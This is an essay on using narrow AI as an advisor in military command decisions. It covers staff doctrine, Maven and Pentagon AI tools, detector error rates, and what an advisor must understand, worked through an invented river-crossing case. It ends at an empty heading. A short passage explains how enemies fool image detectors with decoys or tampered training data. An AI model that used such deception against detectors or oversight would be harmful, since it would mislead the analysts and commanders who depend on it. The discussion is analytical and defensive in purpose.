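# Narrow AI as an Advisor in Command Decisions

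## Command, staff advice and narrow AI

Except in the smallest units, military commanders decide how to use their forces with the help of a staff of officers who gather information, prepare plans and make recommendations. Software has helped with this work since the 1970s. Since about 2023, armed forces, most openly those of the United States, have been testing programs that also write, including some that propose plans. Whether such a program can advise a commander the way a good staff officer does depends largely on whether an advisor must understand the reasoning behind its recommendations, as many people believe.

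### Commander and staff

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command belongs to an individual, never to a group, and that person alone is accountable for whatever the command does or fails to do. This legal authority distinguishes a commander from a staff officer of the same rank. A commander can delegate some of it, even to members of the staff, but remains accountable. A staff officer's ability therefore confers no authority to command, and a commander who follows bad advice is responsible for the failure.

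A command decision is a choice about the use of forces that a designated commander has the authority to make and must answer for. Usually the commander selects a course of action, meaning a plan for carrying out a mission, from several candidates. The Army divides what these decisions involve into the "science of war" and the "art of war". The science covers movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of weapons, which can be worked out with calculations and tables. The art covers leadership, the complexity of operations and uncertainty about the enemy, and good commanders give it most of their attention. Much of the debate over AI concerns how far a machine that is good at such calculations can help in dealing with an uncertain enemy.

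### From report to order

In an invented case, a division has orders to cross a river and seize a rail junction beyond it. Its engineers report that shellfire has damaged one of its two mobile bridges and that repairs will take thirty hours. In the Army's terms, the report on its own is data, an unprocessed observation. It becomes information when the engineer section of the staff combines it with the position of the other bridge and the state of the roads. It becomes knowledge when the section works out what it means for the operation, which is that the division can cross on one bridge now or on two in thirty hours. Understanding, the highest level, comes when someone applies judgement to the whole situation and sees, for instance, that a single bridge would force every vehicle through one spot within range of the enemy's guns.

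The engineers keep this in their running estimate, a staff section's continuously updated assessment of the situation and its effect on the plan. The estimate covers facts and assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activity and civil considerations. The usual form ends with conclusions and recommendations, including their risks. *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), written by Army trainers and published in Small Wars Journal, argues that this order is backwards. It reports that commanders often leave meetings without what they need because staffs brief raw figures, such as a percentage of combat power. It compares the staff's job to the sum 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The commander needs the nine, and the officer must be able to produce the two, the four and the three on request. An AI program might give the commander a conclusion without any supporting work that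 anyone could check.

Recommendations from the staff sections feed into what the Army calls the military decision-making process. It has seven steps: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, analyse each of them, compare them, obtain the commander's approval of one, and write the order. According to The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, commanders with a staff use the process for anything from crisis response to large-scale combat.

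At the river the planners develop two courses of action, to cross tonight on the single bridge or to wait for the repair. They analyse both by war-gaming, in which some officers play the enemy and answer each move. Crossing tonight puts the leading brigade over the river before enemy reserves arrive, but leaves it dependent on one bridge for fuel and ammunition. Waiting makes the crossing safer but the fight on the far bank harder. The planners score the plans against criteria set beforehand, such as speed, expected losses and ease of supply, and recommend waiting.

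The commander chooses to cross tonight. A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Her superior's intent is to stop enemy trains from reaching a besieged city, and a thirty-hour delay would let several through. She accepts the risk of the single bridge, moves her own artillery up to cover it, and the staff writes the order. The staff made no miscalculation, but they and the commander differed over how much danger the purpose was worth, and only she had the authority to settle that. A wrong repair time, by contrast, would have been an error carried into every later step. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors grow more troublesome as planning goes on.

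Often there is no time for any of this. The Army also recognises intuitive decisions, in which an experienced commander sees a familiar pattern and reaches a conclusion without knowing quite how. Intuition is faster than analysis but tends to produce an acceptable plan rather than the best one. When time allows, commanders have the staff check whether the plan is feasible. The Army thus tolerates some judgement that the commander, who answers for the result, can't fully explain, but it looks to the staff for work that other people can verify. Not all sound military judgement comes with reasons, but machines are now taking on mostly the staff's work.

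Military writers also sort decisions by scale into levels. At the tactical level, commanders fight battles and engagements. Captain William Carpenter made a tactical decision near Dak To in June 1966 when North Vietnamese troops surrounded his company and he had aircraft aim napalm at the smoke marking his own position. At the operational level, commanders run campaigns, which link many battles to one end. When General Matthew Ridgway took over the Eighth Army in Korea at the end of 1950, he had to decide whether the whole army should stand and hold or attack. The U.S. Army manual recounts both episodes. At the strategic level, political and senior military leaders set the aims of a war and the means they will commit to it, as President Truman did when he kept the fighting confined to Korea. Fuel and distance constrain tactical plans much more tightly than strategic ones, so a machine's success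 with tactical plans is weak evidence about how it would do with strategic ones.

### The software

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To make a program that can tell a tank from a lorry, developers give it thousands of labelled photographs instead of writing rules. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting program, called a model, can sort new photographs if they are similar enough to the training photographs.

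A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in a piece of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. It responds to a prompt with text, and often with plans or code. An agent, as the term is now used, is usually a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps, such as querying a database and then drafting a report, without a new prompt for each.

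A decision-support system is software, using any technique, that informs or recommends a decision and leaves the choice to a person. Early systems ran on decision trees that people built by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Developers have since moved from writing rules to training models on data, and image models now pick out vehicles in sensor feeds. Palantir, a US data company, says its MetaConstellation platform combines several kinds of model, takes in satellite, radar and social-media feeds, and answers questions in plain English. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

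Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes software that gathers and displays what is happening from software that suggests courses of action. Drinkall argues that a suggested plan changes the commander's set of choices, while a better display gives a clearer picture of events. Thunderforge is an example of software that suggests plans. The Pentagon commissioned this prototype in March 2025 from a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to draft operation plans and war-game them for US commands in the Pacific and Europe.

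### Two meanings of "narrow AI"

"Narrow AI" can mean AI built or trained for a limited range of tasks. The face-recognition software that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine is narrow in this sense because it takes a photograph and returns a likely identity. The term can also mean machine learning of any kind, as distinct from a hypothetical machine with the breadth of a human mind. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, two scholars of strategy, use it this way when they argue that machine learning cannot make the inferences command requires.

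When nearly every machine-learning system did one job, it hardly mattered whether "narrow" referred to a system's range of tasks or to the limits of its training. The distinction matters for general-purpose language models. The same model can summarise a regulation, write code and propose a plan for a river crossing, although nobody built it for any of these tasks in particular. Its range of tasks is not narrow, but some people still call it narrow because it learned from existing text, and what it learned may not apply to a situation without precedent. A developer can also make a narrow product from a general model by restricting its answers to an approved set of documents. The US Army has a similar chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on a curated store of approved procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

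The task-based meaning is more useful because anybody can check it against a given system. It also suggests the idea of a bounded task, which has a fixed kind of input and output and a standard for checking each output. Finding vehicles in a photograph is a bounded task, but advising whether to cross the river tonight is not, because officers might still disagree about the advice after the battle. Wood and colleagues go further and propose that people in these debates avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the system they mean, since a sound criticism of one type of system may not apply to another.

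### Instrument, advisor, decision-maker

A machine used as an instrument reports a reading, as a fuel gauge does, or a model that marks a shape in a satellite image as a tank with 90 per cent confidence. Someone can go and look to check whether the reading is right. A machine used as an advisor recommends what to do and gives reasons. A machine is a decision-maker when its output takes effect without anyone choosing to act on it, as when a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at an incoming missile.

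The role of a piece of software depends on how people use it. If an image model also ranks the tanks it finds and passes the ranking to the officers who plan strikes, it has begun to recommend, though without giving reasons. If those officers approve every line unread, the model is in effect making the decisions. Drinkall describes three ways to deploy a language model: as a chatbot that advises people, as a system that suggests courses of action but cannot execute them, and as an agent with authority to act. The first two could both serve as advisors. The advisor's role is the hard case because a commander may want reasons for a recommendation, which she would not need for a gauge reading. If she asks why she should not cross tonight, she needs an answer that has something to do with how the system produced its recommendation.

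Writers disagree about whether narrow AI can fill that role. Optimists writing in War on the Rocks, a US defence journal, argue that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the data, and that machines can now do much of the work of processing it, including running estimates. They conclude that headquarters should cut the people who produce information and keep the experienced officers who challenge it. Their support comes partly from an Air Force trial in which software drew up courses of action far faster than human planners. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, are sceptical. They argue that current AI reasons only by induction, from observed cases to a pattern, whereas commanders need abduction, the inference from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. They rely partly on exercises at the US Army War College and concede that this evidence is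 anecdotal. Neither side would hand the decision itself to a machine, but they disagree about how much of the thinking before it a staff can delegate and still notice when the result is wrong.

### Adoption by late 2026

Most of the public evidence is American. Drinkall finds the fullest record of contracts in the United States, but also mentions British trials of language models for training and intelligence work, and a Chinese policy that makes AI in military planning a national priority.

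The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has spread language models most widely in office work. Its website for them, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and has since added Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). ChatGPT Mil arrived in August 2026, according to War on the Rocks. The Department of War describes it as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration, that can serve more than three million personnel. The site passed a million users in its first two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and more than two million people used it in one week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more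 than 2 million users in one week*. These counts don't show whether the work got better. Figures for time saved tend to come from the people who built the tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team made with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reports.

The Department of War's Agent Network comes closer to command advice. The department unveiled it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy, with military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational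 systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing during development and fielding. The announcement does not discuss the reasons an agent would give for an option.

Few people are assigned to oversee all this. According to the summary of press reports in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. It was reported in October 2026, the month the audit was published, that the Marine Corps had told units at every echelon to give authorised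 personnel their own accounts on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI platform for combining battlefield data and planning strikes.

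## Imagery analysis and administrative work as bounded tasks

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, started in 2017, when drones over conflict zones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the original programme as a narrow experiment in picking out objects of interest from that footage. This was a much smaller job than planning strikes, and it was bounded, since anyone with the picture could see whether the software had marked an object correctly. Software can do such a job well without understanding anything about war, but fairly small changes to the job can make that understanding necessary.

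### How an image detector works

Suppose an army wants software to find mobile missile launchers in overhead photographs. People label the training photographs by drawing a box around every launcher. The training set also needs plenty of photographs without launchers, preferably showing fuel tankers, crane lorries and other things of roughly the same shape, because otherwise the model may learn to mark any long vehicle. The developers keep some of the labelled photographs out of training and use them afterwards to measure how well the model does on new pictures.

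For a new photograph the model produces boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a launcher only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten boxes with that score are right, and this may no longer be true for different kinds of pictures. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the software flags an image for an analyst. A low threshold catches more launchers but also more fuel tankers, so whoever sets it must judge how much analysts' time is worth spending to avoid missing a launcher. The analyst looks at each flagged image, compares it with earlier pictures of the same place or with other intelligence, and accepts or rejects it.

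Engineers judge such a detector by its error rates. Recall is the share of images with launchers that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without launchers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that show a launcher, and it depends on both the detector and how rare launchers are.

Suppose a detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent scans 10,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher. It flags 95 of the launcher images and 2 per cent of the other 9,900, or 198.

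| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 95 divided by 293, or about 32 per cent, so about two flags in three are wrong. This happens even though the detector leaves 98 per cent of the empty images unflagged, because there are 99 empty images for every one with a launcher. If only 10 of the 10,000 images showed a launcher, the same detector's precision would fall below 5 per cent. To judge how far to trust a flag, a commander therefore needs to know the false-alarm rate and roughly how common launchers are, as well as the share of launchers the detector finds.

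The detector is still well worth having. At half a minute per image, one analyst would need 83 hours to review the whole set. Reviewing only the 293 flagged images takes about two and a half hours, and one in three of them shows a launcher, compared with one in a hundred across the whole set.

The software also doesn't need to understand what a launcher is for. An analyst can confirm or reject each detection by looking at the photograph, just as a customs officer can open a suitcase without knowing why a sniffer dog picked it out. If the model has mistaken a fuel tanker for a launcher, the analyst can reject it without knowing how the model arrived at its score.

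That check covers only the 293 flagged images, though, and the five missed launchers are among the 9,707 that nobody opens. Spot checks are a poor way to find them, since a random thousand of those images would contain about half a launcher on average. The practical way to estimate misses is to run the detector on images in which people have already marked every launcher. Users learn a detector's precision from daily work, but they need this kind of test to estimate its recall, and the test is useful only if its images resemble those of the area the drones are now flying over.

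### Drafting, summarising and filling in forms

Many bounded tasks at a headquarters don't involve images. Copying a serial number from a maintenance form into a database has one right answer, and so do most entries in a request for artillery shells. Drafting a memo in a prescribed format is less bounded, but an officer reads the draft before signing it.

Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, divides the daily work of the Pentagon's staff into five stages: a requirement arrives, an office assigns it, someone analyses it, someone writes the paper or briefing, and someone follows it through. Canter did this work in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and is confident that software can take over much of it. He also warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Assigning requests is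 a better candidate for automation than analysis because it is easy to check whether a request went to the right office. Analysis includes deciding what the problem is, and Canter describes many of the strategic questions that reach these officers as complex and ambiguous.

Summarizing is harder to classify as a bounded task than filling in forms. A summary can add something that isn't in the original, much like a false alarm, or leave out something that matters, much like a miss. A reader who doubts a sentence can check it against the original, but nothing in the summary shows what was left out, and a reader who goes through the whole original to find out has saved no time.

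There is little public evidence on how often models omit or invent things in military paperwork. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report. They found that it performed well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. But when they asked it on two different days which military documents would benefit from summaries, the answers differed for no apparent reason, and they consider this inconsistency a major concern for any military use. The test suggests that an ordinary commercial model could already do this work passably. However, they report no error rates, and the model behind Copilot, GPT-4 Turbo, had training data only up to October 2023, so the test doesn't show how often a 2026 model makes such errors. The time that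 the 101st Airborne saved on its cyber workflow doesn't measure errors either.

How bounded a summarising task is also depends on who reads the summary. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) argue that a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer could not responsibly be given to a senior commander. The officer knows the background well enough to notice a missing warning sign or an invented fact, and the commander may not. The task is therefore much less bounded for the commander, even if the software and the text are identical.

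Logistics paperwork has a different weakness, which is the data it relies on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, examine how to keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. AI has sped up the Army's process for directing artillery fire, so guns can run out of shells sooner, and resupply takes a great deal of information and coordination. The software they propose would gather stock levels, report which units are likely to run short and suggest ways to supply them. They conclude that writing the software is the easier part, because much of the data sits with individual units in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that have no common format. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a similar admission from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said the department was very good at tactical uses but not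 at connecting its supply-chain data. A program using week-old stock figures could complete a request form correctly and still send shells to the wrong battery.

Language models may not suit much of this work. When Johansson and Riihonen pressed Copilot on logistics, its answers shifted from route planning and stock control to text analysis, answering questions and producing documents. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, but Johansson and Riihonen also doubt that a language model adds much to existing inventory software.

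### Sorting tasks by data and judgement

Many of these differences fit a scheme from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, which breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here has its statistical meaning of filling in missing information from the information at hand, so a detector that marks a launcher is predicting, even though the launcher is already there. Judgement means deciding how much different outcomes matter, such as how many wasted hours are acceptable to avoid missing one launcher. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this raises the demand for judgement, because somebody has to decide what each prediction is for.

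In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that a machine can apply a commander's judgement many times if the commander can say beforehand exactly which action should follow which prediction. How well a task suits a machine therefore depends on the quality of the data and on whether anyone can settle the judgement in advance. They expect full automation of many tasks in areas such as logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and the judgement is clear. Automation is dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the machine acts on bad information. An autonomous weapon, for example, might fire on civilians or friendly troops. Much intelligence and planning work has plentiful data but requires difficult judgement, so it calls for people and machines together. People have the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgement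 is difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay think military operations usually resemble this last case, and they conclude that more reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that commercial AI succeeds partly because the institutions around it are orderly, so armed forces are also more likely to use AI in orderly settings. The spread of chatbots through Pentagon offices fits that expectation. Maven's use in a bombing campaign seems to fit it less well, although modern targeting staffs work with lists, forms and approvals, and are in some ways very orderly.

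The 2020 essay is dated in two respects. It treats logistics as well suited to automation because peacetime bureaucracy gives the work a clear structure, but the ammunition case shows that plentiful data can still be inaccessible to a program. It also predates the chatbots, which make its distinction between prediction and judgement less clear. When a language model drafts a plan, it in effect sets a trade-off between casualties and speed, even if nobody chose that trade-off.

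The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a more practical scheme for commanders. It assesses a particular system in a particular setting on scope, data, and human-machine interaction. The scope test covers how well people have defined and understood the system's purpose, including which uses are wrong. The data test covers whether the training data support the system's conclusions, how often they are updated, and what is odd about them. The interaction test covers what the operator and the software can do as a single system, including whether the operator can check the output, which Goldfarb and Lindsay's grid leaves out.

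Applying both schemes to five tasks gives roughly the following.

| Task | Data | Judgement | Suited to | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in ammunition requests | Plentiful but scattered | Clear | Automation | Stock figures may be out of date |
| Finding launchers in photographs | Plentiful for familiar terrain and equipment | Clear | Automation, with an analyst's check | New terrain or a deceptive enemy |
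| Summarising intelligence reports | Plentiful but uneven | Partly difficult | People and machines together | The reader may be unable to notice omissions |
| Ranking targets for attack | Patchy | Difficult, unless a commander has fixed the priorities | People, with machine help | Nobody may know who set the ranking |
| Deciding whether to cross a river tonight | Sparse | Difficult | People | The enemy's response is uncertain |

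For the river crossing, more data would help only up to a point. Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions that follow physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about what people will do. They note that enough tosses of a fair coin will show that it lands heads half the time, but not how it will land next. They apply the same point to an enemy's next move, and they want extra scrutiny of any system meant to predict it.

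### New terrain and decoys

The launcher row of the table holds only while the photographs resemble the training set. *AI for Military Decision-Making* gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained only on images of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. This example is hypothetical, but the brief also describes models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains until 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits and the models began to fail.

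The worked example shows why such a failure is hard to notice. Suppose snow cuts the detector's recall from 95 per cent to 60 while its false-alarm rate stays the same. It now flags 258 images instead of 293, which looks to the analyst like a slightly quieter day. The detector is missing 40 launchers instead of five, all in unflagged images that nobody opens. The analyst can still check each flag accurately, but those checks don't reveal the missed launchers.

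Testers therefore have to test the detector again on labelled images from the new conditions. CSET recommends that units be certified regularly and that commanders set the time, place and context in which their people may use a system. Testing is easier when a tool has a narrow scope. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that works out from an image which areas a sniper at a given point can see. Testers can cover most of what could go wrong with such a tool, but they are much less likely to manage this for the all-purpose "battle buddy" that some companies have demonstrated, which identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to drones.

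An enemy will also try to fool the detector deliberately. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that once AI can solve a problem well, a clever adversary will change the problem or tamper with the AI's training data. The cheapest method is probably the old one, building dummies. Suppose the enemy sets out inflatable launchers that appear in 100 of the 9,900 images without real ones, and the detector flags 95 per cent of these too. It now produces 386 flags, of which 95 are real launchers, and precision drops from 32 per cent to 25 per cent.

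The drop in precision matters less than the analyst's loss of the ability to check the model's output by eye. An analyst can look at a fuel tanker and reject it, but a good dummy looks like a launcher to the analyst too. Studying the photograph more closely won't help, because the model and the analyst are working from the same deceptive evidence. The analyst needs other evidence, such as a heat reading, radio traffic, or the absence of tyre tracks, and may have to ask why anyone would park a launcher in the open. The input and output are the same as before, but the visual check was the reason it didn't matter whether the software understood launchers.

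Rare equipment is hard for AI to detect even without deception. Armed forces hide their most valuable weapons, so there may be only a handful of photographs of a new launcher to train a detector on. Probasco and colleagues think traditional intelligence analysis is more useful than AI in such cases, because an analyst can combine a few pieces of evidence with a wider knowledge of the situation.

### Maven and the step from finding to ranking

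"This is a launcher" is a claim about a photograph, while "Strike this first" also claims that the launcher belongs to the enemy, that destroying it now matters more than destroying the other targets, and that the attack is worth the risk to anyone nearby. An analyst can't settle these additional claims by looking at the photograph. The outcome of the strike won't settle them either, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the second target on the list had come first.

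Some rankings are still bounded because a person settles the judgement beforehand, which is Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception. A commander can order that launchers within range of the crossing come before all other targets, and software that sorts a list by that rule is doing clerical work that anyone can verify. The ranking is harder to treat as clerical when it comes from weights that developers chose or that a model learned from past strikes, though the list on the screen may look the same.

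Maven is the best-documented case of a system that has grown from one job towards the other. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. That often-repeated comparison covers the number of staff, not how often the targets were right. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as transport) had licences.

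The software gained functions as it gained users. In a demonstration described by Newsmax, a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessing the available forces and presenting a commander with options. A language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude, let users ask questions in ordinary English. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, the system replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the military used to analyse data. Under CSET's scope test, this growth is a reason for caution, because a good record at finding vehicles in drone footage is no evidence about the quality of the options Maven presents.

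It is not entirely clear from public sources how far Maven itself ranks targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list what AI decision-support systems in general can do for different users. For an air defender, such a system reports possible airborne threats and the units available to intercept them. For the officer who directs a corps's artillery and missiles, it reports likely threats, relays their "priority for engagement" and suggests which unit should attack. "Relays" could mean that a person has set the priority and the software only passes it on.

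The fullest official account of Maven in combat concerns Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the same conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, as Harper reports. Stanley's figure comes to about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams can work in parallel, so the rate doesn't show that anyone rushed a particular check, but it does show how many checks they had to make time for. The total doesn't show how many of the 13,000 were the right targets. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how the system had performed in the war.

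Detecting a vehicle is a separate task from deciding whether to attack it, as one strike in which Maven reportedly played a part shows. On the night in October 2019 when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the strike killed two men and that a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

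If Barakat is right, the detector did its bounded task well by finding a vehicle that the human observers had overlooked. The error came when a commander, in the middle of a battle, judged that a vehicle near the raid was hostile. A more precise detector would not have prevented this. A better one might even lead to more such errors, because it would give commanders more vehicles to decide about.

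It is unknown whether Maven has made such errors more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examines Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017 after training them on thousands of hours of local drone footage. He finds no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased after its introduction. These findings count against the claim that AI has made targeting more humane, but they do not show that the software caused the increase, because the number of US strikes that involved Maven's algorithms is still classified.

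Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses of AI with separate problems. In practice a single platform now does both, and a user may move from one to the other without noticing. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, disputes the idea that human judgement is safe as long as a person approves each strike, because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An officer who approves the third target on a list has considered that target, but perhaps not those left off the list. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, can weaken even the officer's review of the third target.

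An article in War on the Rocks (2026) proposes that military doctrine specify where commanders must keep a real choice, and that the software be required to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty at those points. The article acknowledges that this could slow the process, and speed is the benefit the Pentagon most often advertises. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools can cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

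## What an advisor needs to understand, and why

Admiral Cooper's promise that people will always make the final decision is reassuring only if those people can judge the software's output. A good advisor helps a commander do that. Many officers believe that only someone who understands the reasons for a recommendation can help in this way, but whether they are right depends on what "understands" means. Commanders already depend on many things they don't understand, such as satellite navigation.

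### Knowing that a plan is good and understanding why

Suppose a planning program advises the division at the river to cross tonight on its one working bridge, and this is the best plan available. A major on the staff believes the recommendation because she knows the program has done well in exercises. If the program is as reliable as she thinks, she arguably knows that the division should cross tonight, but she may have no idea why.

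The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is true takes more than knowing that it is true and knowing the reason. If someone told the major that the division should cross tonight because enemy reserves will arrive in the morning, she could remember and repeat this without understanding it. In Hills's account, to understand it she must be able to follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case where the facts are a little different. She could then work out without help that the case for crossing tonight would be much weaker if the reserves were three days away.

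Understanding is therefore harder to pass on than knowledge. The program can give the major its conclusion, and even its reasons, in one sentence, but she can learn to reason from them only by working through the problem.

Some philosophers reply that understanding why is just knowing why, and that people can have more or less of it. That dispute doesn't matter to a commander, who needs an advisor with these abilities whatever they are called. Paulina Sliwa raises a more practical objection in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She argues that a list of abilities like Hills's can't account for the importance of first-hand experience to moral understanding. If Sliwa is right, an officer who has never seen what shellfire does to a town may lack some of that understanding, however well she explains the fire plan. Language models have no such experience. Many junior staff officers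 don't have it either, yet armies still take their advice on technical matters such as bridges. Sliwa's objection therefore matters most for decisions about whose lives to risk.

The U.S. Army defines understanding in a similarly practical way, as knowing enough about a situation to change it by acting. In its doctrine, the judgement that turns a staff's knowledge into understanding comes from experience, expertise and intuition. The Army also distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down in orders and databases, from tacit knowledge, which stays in a person's head. Its manual assigns tacit knowledge to individuals and "not technology".

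That line dates from 2019, and language models have made it less certain, because the enormous amount people write probably contains traces of some things they know but never state. But nobody has written down everything that matters about this division, such as which battalion commander always reports that he is nearly ready. The manual also says that uncertainty and lack of time prevent perfect understanding before a decision, so an advisor can only be expected to understand enough to help with that decision.

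### Five abilities and one river crossing

Hills's account and the Army's emphasis on action and purpose suggest five abilities a commander can reasonably ask of an advisor. The advisor should be able to give the reasons for a recommendation, say what would change it, adapt it when a fact changes, relate it to the commander's intent, and say where the advisor's knowledge ends. The commander can test each ability with a question. The last column of the table gives answers that sound acceptable but show no understanding.

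| Ability | The commander asks | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reasons | Why tonight? | Crossing tonight scored highest. |
| Say what would change the recommendation | What would make you tell me to wait? | A significant change in the situation. |
| Adapt it when a fact changes | The exit road has turned to mud, so the bridge will carry half as many vehicles. What now? | The recommendation stands. |
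| Relate it to the commander's intent | What if we can't take the rail junction by morning? | We keep attacking until we have it. |
| Say where one's knowledge ends | What are you least sure of? | Confidence in the plan is 87 per cent. |

Better answers need figures. Suppose the leading brigade has 1,200 vehicles, the bridge carries 150 an hour, and the crossing starts at nine in the evening. The last vehicle finishes crossing at five in the morning, eight hours later. The staff expects the enemy's reserves at nine that morning. The reason to cross tonight is that the brigade would have four hours to prepare its defences, whereas a thirty-hour wait would let the reserves reach the far bank first.

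The same figures show what would change the recommendation. The brigade has twelve hours before the reserves arrive, so it needs to cross at 100 vehicles an hour at least, and at that rate it would have no time left to prepare defences. If the rate drops below 100, or if the reserves could arrive before five, the advisor should probably tell the commander to wait. Knowing this, she can post an officer at the bridge to count vehicles and ask her intelligence section to watch the roads the reserves would use.

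Then the exit road turns to mud and the rate falls to 75 vehicles an hour, so only 900 would be across by nine in the morning. An advisor who understands the plan might suggest sending the tanks, infantry and guns in the first 900 and leaving 300 supply vehicles for later. The commander would then have a revised plan and know its risk, which is that the brigade would have to fight its first battle with only the fuel and ammunition it carried over. She might decide that this is too dangerous.

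The question about the junction tests whether the advisor knows what the operation is for. The operation is meant to stop the trains, and taking the junction is one way to do that. If the attack stalls, engineers could cut the line somewhere else, or artillery might reach it from ground the brigade already holds. An advisor who treats the junction as the goal could recommend losing a battalion to take it even when it no longer matters.

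For the last question, a good advisor separates the parts of the estimate. The engineers measured the bridge's capacity themselves, so that figure is reliable. The arrival time of the reserves comes from a single radio intercept that is a day old. Nobody on the staff knows whether the enemy commander will send his reserves to the river at all. A single score of 87 per cent combines all of this, so the commander can't tell which fact to check first.

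The major could prepare for the question about reasons by memorising a paragraph, but preparing for the question about the mud is much harder because she doesn't know in advance which fact will change. None of the five abilities requires consciousness or a mind that works like a human one. A program that dependably had all five would meet this standard for an advisor.

### Advice has to survive a change in the facts

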